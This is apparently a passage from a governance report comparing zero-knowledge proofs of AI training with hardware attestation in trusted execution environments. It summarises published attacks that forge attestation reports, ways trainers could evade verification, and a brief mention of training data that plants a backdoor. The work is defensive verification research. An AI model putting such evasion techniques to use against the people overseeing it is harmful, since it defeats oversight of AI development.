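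A small chance of detection can deter cheating. Cankaya assumes that the cheater wants to stay hidden, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. A 10% chance of exposure might deter a state that would lose a valuable treaty. The deterrent is weaker if the state can plausibly blame a mismatch on faulty hardware.

A proof's main advantage over the sealed room is secrecy. In the room, a computer the verifier controls processes the prover's weights and data in readable form. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter, and that a rigged device could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement. With a proof, the secret data never enters a machine the verifier controls. Other governments can also check the proof later without sending inspectors or trusting any of the three clusters.

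Proving sampled steps requires the same taps, stored record and repeatable arithmetic as rerunning them, and it can also miss brief tampering. It also checks less of the training for the money. If three clusters with the same type of GPU as the trainer each repeated 1,000 full steps, the computing would cost about $3 million, plus the cost of building and guarding the room. The corresponding proofs would cost $14 million and cover only 2,048 tokens per step.

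## What hardware attestation of a training run certifies

With hardware attestation, the trainer runs the whole training run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the chips sign a report of the code that ran there. Nobody has to prove or repeat any training steps, and the GPUs can use their normal floating-point arithmetic. How much the report establishes about the data and the loss depends on what the code does after it starts.

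### From the chip's key to a signed report

A typical attested job uses a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs. The training program runs on the processor in a confidential virtual machine (VM), a TEE that holds a complete operating system. Intel calls this feature TDX. The GPUs have a protected mode of their own, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) pieces together from Nvidia's driver code, patents and public statements. A job goes through these stages:

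1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. Further certificates link this one to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, it performs a secure boot. A fixed first program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the next.
3. The GPU combines its built-in secret with hashes of the firmware to create an attestation key. It signs a certificate for this key with the identity key.
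4. The processor loads the VM and hashes its contents. This hash is the launch measurement.
5. A checking program in the VM requests the GPU's certificates and follows them up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any of them have been revoked.
6. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting, and the checking program compares them with reference values from Nvidia.
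7. If everything matches, the VM lets the GPU start work. The two encrypt the data they exchange.
8. The processor signs a report of the launch measurement, called a quote. The outside verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of the expected program.

The GPU's report covers only Nvidia's firmware and settings, so it looks the same for any training job. Only the CPU's quote identifies the training program. If the measured software includes the code that checks the GPU's report, the quote also gives the verifier evidence about the GPU. Otherwise the verifier needs both the quote and the GPU's report.

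### Extending the report to the data and the loss

The launch measurement shows which code started and on which kind of chip. If a trainer runs the same program on two datasets, both runs have the same measurement, because the processor takes the measurement before the program reads the data.

To cover the data, the program must hash the dataset and have the hash signed. Intel's quotes have a 64-byte field that the running program can fill. At the end of a run, the program could fill it with a longer version of the value that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would publish before training:

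H( H(configuration) ∥ root(dataset) ∥ root(starting weights) ∥ root(final weights) ∥ n )

Here n is a random number that the verifier supplies to ensure the report is new. The trainer sends the separate hashes along with the quote, and the verifier recombines them. The program must hash the same bytes that it trains on. If it hashed the files and then read them again from the trainer's disk, the trainer could swap them in between.

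If the loss function is part of the measured program, the launch measurement already covers it. But training software often reads settings, and sometimes code, from files after it starts. In that case, the program has to include those files in the configuration hash and refuse to run anything the hash doesn't cover.

A hash does not show what a program does, so someone the verifier trusts must read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. A trainer who wants to keep the loss function secret could store it in a separate file and have a public program test it before use, as P(S) does for a hidden specification. In a TEE this test is ordinary code, so it adds little computation. A bug in the public program is still dangerous, because an attacker who exploits it after launch can change the training without changing the measurement.

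Large runs need further checks. A job that restarts from saved weights must verify their hash, or the trainer could substitute different weights. The VMs on different servers must also check one another's reports. At eight GPUs per server, the 16,384 GPUs used for Llama 3.1 405B would need 2,048 VMs.

### Support for many GPUs, and the slowdown

Training a large model inside a TEE became practical only recently, because the GPUs must also protect the data they send each other. Nvidia's A100 has no TEE. The H100 has one, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method of protecting data in transit slows training substantially. The paper names the newer B200 as one of the few platforms with full support.

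In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared training speed on one server with eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. They did not test security.

| Model and number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
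| 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

All of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. If the 13% figure held for a whole cluster, attestation would add about $13 million to the cost of a $100 million run.

Asad and Grunseid's result might not hold for a large run, which also sends data between servers, because they did not measure training across servers. With protection on, a B200 cannot exchange data directly with a network card. The data must pass through the processor at each end, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU, while a 400-gigabit network link can carry 50 GB per second. A new standard for connecting devices to confidential VMs could let the data bypass the processor, but their equipment did not yet support it.

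An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much larger slowdowns. Across six models trained on four GPUs, each step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest model, GPT-2 XL. The GPUs combined their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, and each exchange among n GPUs required 4(n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption. Training GPT-2 XL took 142 exchanges per step, or 1,704 rounds. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown to about 3 times.

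Those results are a poor guide to current hardware. Nvidia had not yet released software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated it with their own encryption code. They also trained GPT-2 XL on one text per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the communication.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack by encrypting the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so at this scale. Nvidia announced it in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would sell it from the second half of the year. Nvidia now lists it as in full production. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-native performance" but gives no training measurements. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would still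 span 228 racks, and the links between them would also need protection. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* described existing systems as typically unsuitable for training frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Who the verifier has to trust

An attestation report is convincing only if everyone who could falsify it is honest and careful. *AViD Workshop 2026* names the hardware designer, the manufacturer and those who manage the keys. A training run adds several more:

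| Trusted party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip designers (Intel or AMD, and Nvidia) | A flaw or hidden feature exposes protected memory or signs false reports |
| Chip factories | Someone copies the secret keys or alters the circuits |
| Firmware authors | Signed firmware contains a flaw, yet its hash matches the reference value |
| Key-provisioning and certificate services | They certify a key that is not in a real chip, or fail to revoke a stolen one |
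| Services that publish reference values | They approve altered firmware |
| Authors and reviewers of the software in the VM | The program hashes one dataset and trains on another |
| Anyone with physical access to the server | They extract keys or tamper with memory |

Some Nvidia systems add another company to this list, because a controller made by Microchip performs the first check in the secure boot.

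Outsiders can inspect only part of this chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* could not establish exactly which circuits in the GPU handle attestation, because the design is secret. The paper also reports a scan, made from outside the protected area, of the H100's control registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings. In protected mode, 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do.

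*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes that states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that all parties have verified. Narrow-purpose hardware is easier to inspect than a GPU, but states would have to develop it first.

### Attacks on attested hardware

Researchers published three cheap physical attacks on server TEEs in September and October 2025: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026. They affect Intel's TDX and its older SGX feature, which protects individual programs, as well as SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. Two other attacks on AMD processors, *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL*, require only software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported on both in November.

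| Attack | Products affected | What the researchers achieved | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to SGX-protected memory; defeated AMD's attestation | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Extracted an attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys and, on AMD, signing keys from a protected VM | Under $1,000 |
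| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Made protected VMs use outdated data; forged TDX reports | Low-cost device |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and altered a VM's memory; forged valid reports | None |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Read data from protected VMs | None |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest consequences for AI training. The researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for software that ran without protection. A trainer with such a key could sign any dataset hash. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. Earlier work had estimated that the necessary equipment cost about $170,000.

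Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products are meant to prevent. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel did not assign TEE.fail a vulnerability number and cannot fix the weakness by updating the processor's internal code. AMD planned no firmware update. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) coordinated with both companies when publishing their attack in *DDRop*. AMD did assign a vulnerability number to Skyfall, which needs no physical access.

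The vendors' position makes sense for a customer who rents a server and trusts the cloud company to guard the building. It is much less reassuring when a developer trains a model in its own data centre, because the developer then both makes the claim and controls the hardware. Attestation is therefore more convincing if a third party owns and guards the servers and does not cooperate with the developer.

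An ordinary attestation report does not show whether the processor is in a secure location. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking this, or accepting reports only from a list of specific processors known to be in secure locations. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness that Muhammad Usama Sardar's team found in connections to TEEs. A customer can check a genuine server and still send encrypted data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw would matter to a company that uploads private data for fine-tuning.

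Enclosures that detect tampering would make physical attacks harder. *AViD Workshop 2026* says attestation from inside the building is likely not enough on its own against a state that controls the data centre, and suggests adding outside measurements such as power use.

### AF-Tune: checking ordinary GPUs from a processor's TEE

A verifier can avoid relying on GPU attestation if ordinary GPUs do the training and a processor's TEE checks samples of their work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AF-Tune, such a system for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a secret model. The company supplies the data and keeps a hash of it, and the provider publishes a hash of the base model.

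AF-Tune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few steps. During training, the provider stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks blocks at random. A TEE at the provider's site loads each one, confirms that the stored values match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer receives only the pass or fail result, so the weights stay secret.

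The time and storage needed to process 2,048 training examples depend on the model and the block size:

| Model | Plain training | Slowdown | Storage | Checking one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 115 s | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 63 s | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 s |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 24 s | 25–83% | 10–35 GB | 9–74 s |
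| ViT-Large (images) | 7 s | 26–71% | 2–7 GB | 9–22 s |

Larger blocks reduce the slowdown and storage but take longer to check. Training ViT-Large entirely inside the processor's TEE took 211 seconds, about 30 times as long as on a GPU. For Llama, a medium-sized block covers four of the 32 layers for eight steps and takes 48 seconds to check. Checking all the layers for those steps would therefore take about six and a half minutes, or less with several TEEs in parallel.

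Storage could limit longer runs. At the lowest rate for Qwen3, a million examples would need about 87 TB.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on which blocks the customer checks. In one calculation for Llama, the provider replaces 10% of the training examples. Checking 20% of all blocks at random would catch this only 36% of the time. Checking 10%, all chosen from the blocks that receive training data, would catch it 98% of the time, because these checks appear to cover about 85% of the blocks that receive data. A provider who changes the weights in a single step is harder to catch. If the change affects a fifth of the weights, checking 30% of medium-sized blocks would detect it about half the time.

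In the attacks tested, the changes needed to corrupt the model during training were far larger than the rounding differences AF-Tune allows. Someone might still find a subtler attack. The customer must also trust the processor's TEE, which is in the provider's building and therefore exposed to the physical attacks described above.

### Checking private training on older GPUs

Ge and colleagues give the processor's TEE a larger role in a system for checking differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single record on the model. The trainer shrinks each record's gradient if it is longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the combined gradient. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a trainer might leave it out while still promising privacy.

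In this design, an ordinary GPU computes, shrinks and averages the gradients. The TEE adds the noise, updates the weights and recomputes the GPU's result at randomly chosen steps. Because the TEE makes every update, the trainer cannot replace the whole model in an unchecked step, which the sampling schemes in the previous section allow. The GPU can still submit a false gradient, but the TEE rejects any combined gradient longer than C.

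Even a GPU that computes correctly rounds differently from the TEE, so the TEE has to accept small discrepancies. To stop a trainer from exploiting this tolerance at every step, the TEE adds up the discrepancies it finds and ends the run if the total exceeds a fixed limit. When a discrepancy is unusually large, the TEE recomputes the result at higher precision before deciding whether to accept the discrepancy.

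On language tasks, the system took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on a GPU. Running everything inside the processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

The scheme is designed to tolerate occasional cheating. If the TEE checks each step with a probability of 10%, it will miss a lone falsified step 90% of the time, but it will miss all of 50 falsified steps only about 0.5% of the time. Ge and colleagues set their threshold at 50 steps, which was less than 1% of each language run. They tested three ways of using that many false gradients to improve the model. The gain was under one percentage point on most tasks and 2.3 points at most. Tests for leaked training records found no measurable increase in leakage.

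Their own theory shows that a trainer who wanted to expose one person's record could do much more damage. Privacy loss is measured by a number ε, with lower values meaning better protection. If a trainer falsifies M of T steps on a dataset of N records, the worst-case loss ε′ is given by

ε′/ε ≈ √(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1)).

With 50,000 records and 1% of steps falsified, ε′ is about 10,000 times ε, so the guarantee becomes meaningless. Ge and colleagues argue that a trainer who only wants a better model has no reason to attack one person in this way, but a regulator may not want to depend on the trainer's motives.

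The language tests used LoRA on two models with roughly 350 million weights each, so the TEE had to update only the small added matrices. In full training, the GPU would have to send the TEE a gradient for every weight at every step. For a model with 405 billion weights, the gradients would total about 810 GB per step at 16 bits each.

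## What each guarantee rests on and where it fails

A proof of training and an attestation report can both tie a model to a committed dataset and a stated loss. The proof shows that the committed values satisfy the training equations, regardless of which machine computed them. The report shows that a certain program started on a certain kind of chip, so any claim about the data or weights depends on what that program does. The table compares a proof of every training step with a run entirely inside TEEs.

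| Claim | Proof of every step | What the proof relies on | Attested run | What the attestation relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These data | Yes | The hash function, and constraints that tie the data to its commitment | Yes, if the program hashes the data it trains on | The vendor's keys and chip design, and reviewers of the program |
| This loss | Yes, or a hidden loss that passes a public test | Constraints that express the loss correctly | Yes, if the measured code or the configuration hash includes it | The vendor, and reviewers of the program |
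| These weights | Yes | Constraints that tie the weights to their commitment | Yes, if the program hashes the final weights | The vendor, and reviewers of the program |
| This code | No | – | Yes, for the program that started | The vendor, and the absence of bugs that an attacker could exploit after launch |
| This hardware | No | – | Yes, for the type of chip and its firmware, but not its location | The vendor's keys and certificate services |
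| This time | An earliest and a latest time | Public random numbers and a dated record | An earliest and a latest time | The vendor, the verifier's random number and a dated record |
| Secrecy | From the verifier, but not from the prover | The zero-knowledge property and a prover program that does not leak | From the verifier and the machine's owner | The chip's isolation and the building's security |

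Only attestation covers the code and the hardware. Song describes the claim in a FlashProve-Next proof as "about possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". The same is true of proofs of training, so they would not help enforce a ban on training with smuggled chips.

Both routes can narrow down when a training run took place, but neither gives an exact time. If the seed comes from random bits that appear on Monday and the trainer publishes the commitment to the final weights on Friday, the run took place in between. A TEE program can set the same limit on the earliest start time by recording a random number from the verifier before the first step.

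Zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs can hide data from different parties. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data from the verifier, but the prover has to process it in readable form. If a company uploads private records to a fine-tuning service, the proof does not hide those records from the service. A TEE can, because it can conceal the input, the program and the output from the machine's owner, as Allen and colleagues explain.

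Some proof systems don't provide secrecy. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system for language models whose main proof reveals some of the values inside the computation. That is acceptable when the weights are public. If the weights were secret, proofs of this kind that kept reopening the same commitment would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. A LoRA run also reopens the commitment to the same frozen weights at every step, so a long run could leak them too if its proofs were not zero-knowledge.

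Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor hardware attestation forces a trainer to produce evidence. Allen and colleagues distinguish integrity and confidentiality from availability, the assurance that a system keeps responding. A trainer can refuse to run the prover, or can switch off the attested servers. An agreement that relies on either method would have to treat a missing proof or attestation report as a violation.

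### What a verifier of proofs still has to trust

Xia and colleagues say that a proof's guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip vendor. This is true of the mathematics, but a verifier also depends on the people who prepared the system's public values and wrote its constraints and checking program.

Some polynomial commitments need a trusted setup, in which someone picks a secret number s, publishes values derived from it and then destroys it. KZG, a common scheme named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, works this way. To show that a committed polynomial p has the value y at the point z, the prover supplies a value q in disguised form, and the verifier checks, without learning s, that

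p(s) − y = q × (s − z).

The row from the sumcheck example is p(k) = 1 + k. Working modulo 7 with s = 5 gives p(s) = 6. The true value at k = 3 is 4, and q = 1 passes the check because 6 − 4 = 1 × (5 − 3). A cheater who claims the value is 2 needs q = 2, because 6 − 2 = 2 × (5 − 3). Anyone who knows s can work out this q. In a field of realistic size, a cheater who does not know s has almost no chance of finding a q that passes.

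Several parties can run the setup together, each contributing a secret. The setup is safe if at least one party destroys its secret, so two rival states could both take part and each would need to trust only itself.

A mistake in the constraints can be just as damaging and is harder to notice. zkDL proves ReLU by splitting each input into bits. In a four-bit version, the input equals −8b + 4c + 2d + e, where b is the sign bit, and the output is (1 − b) × input. For an input of 5, the correct bits are b = 0, c = 1, d = 0 and e = 1, so the output is 5.

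Now suppose the programmer forgets the constraint c(c − 1) = 0, which forces c to be 0 or 1. The prover can choose b = 1, c = 3, d = 0 and e = 1. These values still add up to 5, but the output becomes 0, so the verifier accepts a false result. Honest proofs would still pass, so tests that used only honest proofs would not reveal the missing constraint.

The security gap in the public zkLLM code had a similar effect. Before timing each version of the program, Xia and colleagues checked that it accepted an unmodified run and rejected shortened inputs, corrupted activations and shortened weight files. It passed these tests but also accepted a run in which only the weight values had changed, because the code did not tie those values to the claim. They describe this as a limitation of the code. In a training prover, the same fault could let a trainer prove one run and publish a commitment to the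 weights from another.

### False proofs under the Fiat–Shamir transform

Non-interactive proofs also depend on an assumption about hash functions. The prover derives each challenge by hashing the earlier messages, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Cryptographers can prove this sound if the hash function behaves like a completely random function, but a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run. The blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that idealised models of this kind can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

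Researchers already knew of protocols for which the Fiat-Shamir transform fails with a real hash function, but those protocols were designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed a failure in a standard system based on GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol that several proofs of training use. For any choice of hash function, the paper shows how to construct a computation and a valid-looking proof of a false statement about that computation.

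They then extended the attack to any computation and any desired output. They could construct a version of the computation that gives the same results as the original, and a proof that the verifier accepts for the desired output even if that output is wrong. Any security guarantee would therefore have to depend on how the computation is written, not only on what it computes. Their main attack tailors the computation to the cryptography in use. Attacks without this tailoring need either a computation with a very large number of layers or extra assumptions.

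Security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the paper is exciting as theory but that he does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. Cryptographers have published dozens of papers since 1986 on odd cases in which the transform fails. Schneier considers the new case slightly less odd but still highly contrived, and far from the computations people would naturally want to prove.

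The guarantee from a proof of training depends heavily on who writes the constraints. If the verifier fixes them in advance, the trainer cannot replace them with specially built equivalents. A design that hides the training specification gives the trainer more freedom, although the specification is then an input to a fixed checking program.

A verifier can avoid the transform by sending random challenges during a live exchange, which is how Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM. The record of that exchange would not convince outsiders, because they could not rule out that the two sides had agreed on the challenges beforehand. Live challenges may be acceptable for an agreement between two states, but they would not suit a developer who wants to convince the public. They also would not work for recursive proofs such as Kaizen's, which have to derive the challenges by hashing.

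Simple programming errors are probably a greater risk than contrived computations. If a programmer leaves part of the public statement out of the hash, for instance, a cheating prover can change that part after learning the challenges.

### Machine-checked proofs as a remedy

A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical argument, which removes the risk that a reviewer overlooks a flaw. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and, according to Pogorelec, that the slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A cautious regulator could therefore use the reference verifier instead of the fast C++ one, which the team has only tested.

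A person still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended claim, and the team supplies a visual tool to help. Nobody has formally checked the prover program, so the provider has weaker assurance than the regulator. A bug in the prover should not make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the provider's weights, for example if the program masked them with predictable numbers.

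Song's FlashProve-Next also has machine-checked soundness results, and the paper labels each technical claim as resting on a Lean proof, a written proof, an assumption or a measurement. It does not settle whether the faster version of its prover is fully zero-knowledge. Lean's *ArkLib* describes a broader project to verify proof systems of this type.

All of these efforts started with inference or general-purpose proof systems. A training prover would need further theorems about the backward pass, the optimiser and the links between steps.

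### Elliptic curves, hashes and quantum computers

Many proof systems use commitments based on elliptic curves. In the Pedersen commitment, the row (1, 2) becomes hʳ × g₀¹ × g₁². The commitment is binding only because nobody knows the number t for which g₁ = g₀ᵗ. Someone who found t could open the same commitment to the row (1 + t, 1), because g₀¹⁺ᵗ × g₁ equals g₀ × g₁². A sufficiently large quantum computer could find t.

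Hash-based commitments avoid this danger. Xia and colleagues describe them as "plausibly post-quantum", meaning that no known quantum attack would break them. Systems based on mathematical problems about lattices are an emerging alternative. The table shows which commitments some of the provers in earlier sections use.

| Prover | Commitment | Elliptic curve | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Hyrax-style | BLS12-381 | No |
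| VeriLoRA | Hyrax-style | BLS12-381 | No |
| DeepProve | A variant of KZG | BN254 | Yes |
| ZKTorch | KZG | BN254 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Merkle trees over data in an error-correcting code | None | No |

Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that could run a large language model from end to end, but FlashProve, which appeared the same month, does. Razzaq reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve as offering post-quantum security. A sumcheck-based training prover could also switch to a hash-based commitment, because the commitment is largely independent of the rest of the system. In the comparison described earlier, switching to hashes made proofs about seven times larger but quicker to produce and check.

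Breaking the curves would not immediately expose old training data. A Pedersen commitment hides its contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, because for every possible row there is some blinding value r that gives the same commitment. However, anyone who broke the curves could then produce false proofs. Older proofs would still be good evidence if a reliable record showed that they existed before anyone could break the curves.

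Attestation has the same weakness, since chips sign their reports with public-key cryptography. Intel's reports, called quotes, use elliptic-curve signatures, for example. An attacker who could compute a vendor's private root key from the public key could certify chips that don't exist. Secrecy is also at risk, because if two chips use elliptic curves to agree on an encryption key, someone could record their traffic now and decrypt it after breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography.

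Attestation could also rely on hash functions for protection against quantum attacks. One of the US post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built only from hash functions, and chip vendors could use it to sign their reports. The standard is also mild evidence for the security of hash-based proofs, but it is weaker evidence for newer hash functions such as Poseidon, which the sampling design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses.

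### What neither route shows

Neither a zero-knowledge proof nor hardware attestation can show that a dataset matches its label. A trainer can commit to a folder called "licensed news articles" that contains pirated books, and both the proof and the attestation will be valid. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted system can guarantee that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it was raining. Signatures or authorised-data proofs from a third party can help, but verifiers must then trust that third party.

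Evidence about one run also does not cover other runs. A trainer could prove that a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations while training a larger one in another building. It could also keep training the proved model and release the new version, unless customers check that their answers come from the committed weights.

States have other ways to look for hidden runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests using satellite images and intelligence work to find undeclared sites, and tracking AI chips more closely. The report assumes, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres without losing much efficiency. Small sites would then need monitoring too, and the most powerful consumer graphics cards might need controls.

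Other methods could reveal extra work inside a declared site. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that measure power use or other physical signs of activity. Their readings are coarse, so they are less likely to leak trade secrets. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed proofs of memory erasure as a basis for showing what a data centre is doing. In a simple version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill a machine's memory and asks for it back. If the machine promptly returns all of it, its memory has no room for a second model.

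A third gap is that genuine data can still be harmful. A proof or a TEE would certify training on ordinary-looking documents that plant a backdoor. An auditor can run private tests on the data, but these can only find the kinds of problem their designers thought of. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends that states keep part of their tests secret so that developers cannot prepare for them.

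A network can also need much less computation than its size suggests. The attack mentioned earlier, in which a large network imitates a much smaller one, could exploit the way each transformer layer adds its result to its input. If the weights make that result zero, the layer changes nothing, and the provider can skip its arithmetic. Neither a proof nor attestation of the large network's code would reveal the problem.

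A full proof of training makes this trick harder if the starting weights come from public randomness and the verifier fixes the training procedure, because the trainer cannot set the final weights directly. The problem remains when the trainer supplies the starting weights, as in LoRA fine-tuning of a secret base model.

### The case for hardware now

The main argument for attestation is that it already exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* says some leading AI chips have the necessary features, which could allow a rapid rollout to an important share of the world's AI computing. The GPUs also keep their normal floating-point arithmetic, and on recent hardware attestation adds far less overhead than proving every step.

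According to the same report, however, states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify an agreement regulating computations in data centres. Its plan also requires the parties to inspect all the relevant hardware and monitor it continuously to prevent physical attacks, and attestation alone does neither.

Song objects that attestation ties a verification scheme to particular confidential-computing GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that trains on those chips would need another verification method.

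### The case against trusting vendors between rival states

A customer may be content to trust Nvidia or Intel, but a state may not want to trust a company under a rival's jurisdiction. Inspecting the chips cannot fully resolve this concern. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, it is not feasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might do so would destroy it. Inspecting a random sample might miss a change made to only a few chips. The vendor's government could also pressure the services that issue and revoke certificates.

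With a proof, the verifier needs to trust only its own computer. It can run the checking program on an ordinary processor of its choice, and several states can run separately written versions and compare the results. This limited need for trust is the strongest reason to keep working on proofs despite the computation they require, especially for agreements that must survive if relations break down.

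The argument for using zero-knowledge proofs instead of hardware attestation is weaker for the designs that a trainer could afford. Proving every training step requires no trusted hardware, but it would cost many times as much as a frontier training run. Proving only sampled steps is much cheaper, but it depends on devices that record the network traffic, so the verifier must still trust hardware, though a simpler device than a GPU.

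*Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that simple, narrow-purpose hardware outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Older chip factories could make it with both sides supervising. A new security feature inside AI chips, by contrast, might need the cooperation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei and would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

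Zero-knowledge proofs may first be used for inference rather than training. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which model is running is technically feasible and also commercially useful, because it would show whether a deployed model is the one that evaluators tested. Such proofs would also give developers a reason to build the commitments that a proof of training needs.

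### Combining the two

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that convincing evidence will probably require a mix of hardware, cryptography and outside measurement, because each fails differently. How much a combination helps depends on how its parts work together.

The trainer could run every training step inside TEEs and prove only disputed steps. The TEEs would sign a commitment to the weights after each step, and the trainer would keep enough data to reconstruct the weights at any step. If the verifier later suspected that the trainer had stolen a signing key, it could demand proofs of particular steps. At the estimated $14,000 per step, 100 proofs would add $1.4 million to a $100 million run, in addition to the slowdown from the TEEs.

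Proving only disputed steps fails if nobody has a reason to raise a dispute. The data and weights are secret, so a forged record may look the same as a genuine one. The verifier should therefore also request proofs of some randomly chosen steps. Working TEEs catch even a single altered step. If the trainer has defeated them, random proofs would still expose widespread cheating but would probably miss cheating confined to a few steps. The proofs would also have to reproduce the GPUs' rounding, which nobody has yet achieved for the backward pass of a full language model.

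Xia and colleagues discuss a related design based on AF-Tune, the system in which a processor's TEE repeats sampled blocks of a fine-tuning run. Replacing those checks with zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the TEE for the result. They say researchers would have to settle how efficiently the trainer can make commitments throughout the run, which values to store and which to recompute, and what chance of detection a given sampling rate provides.

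A fine-tuning service could also train the model and generate the proof inside a TEE, which would hide the customer's records from the service. An attacker who broke the TEE could read the records but still could not produce a valid proof of a false result. This would suit a customer who needs both privacy and a reliable result, if the model is small enough to prove every step at an acceptable cost.

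For agreements between states, *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests running two hardware systems in parallel. Confidential-computing chips would sign commitments to the data, code and weights, while separate devices would commit to the network traffic. The parties would then test the committed material in a neutral data centre they had built and secured together. A cheater would have to defeat both the chip vendor's system and the network devices, and make the two false records agree. Both systems would still miss a run at an undeclared site, and a flaw in the neutral data centre could expose the secrets of every party that used it.
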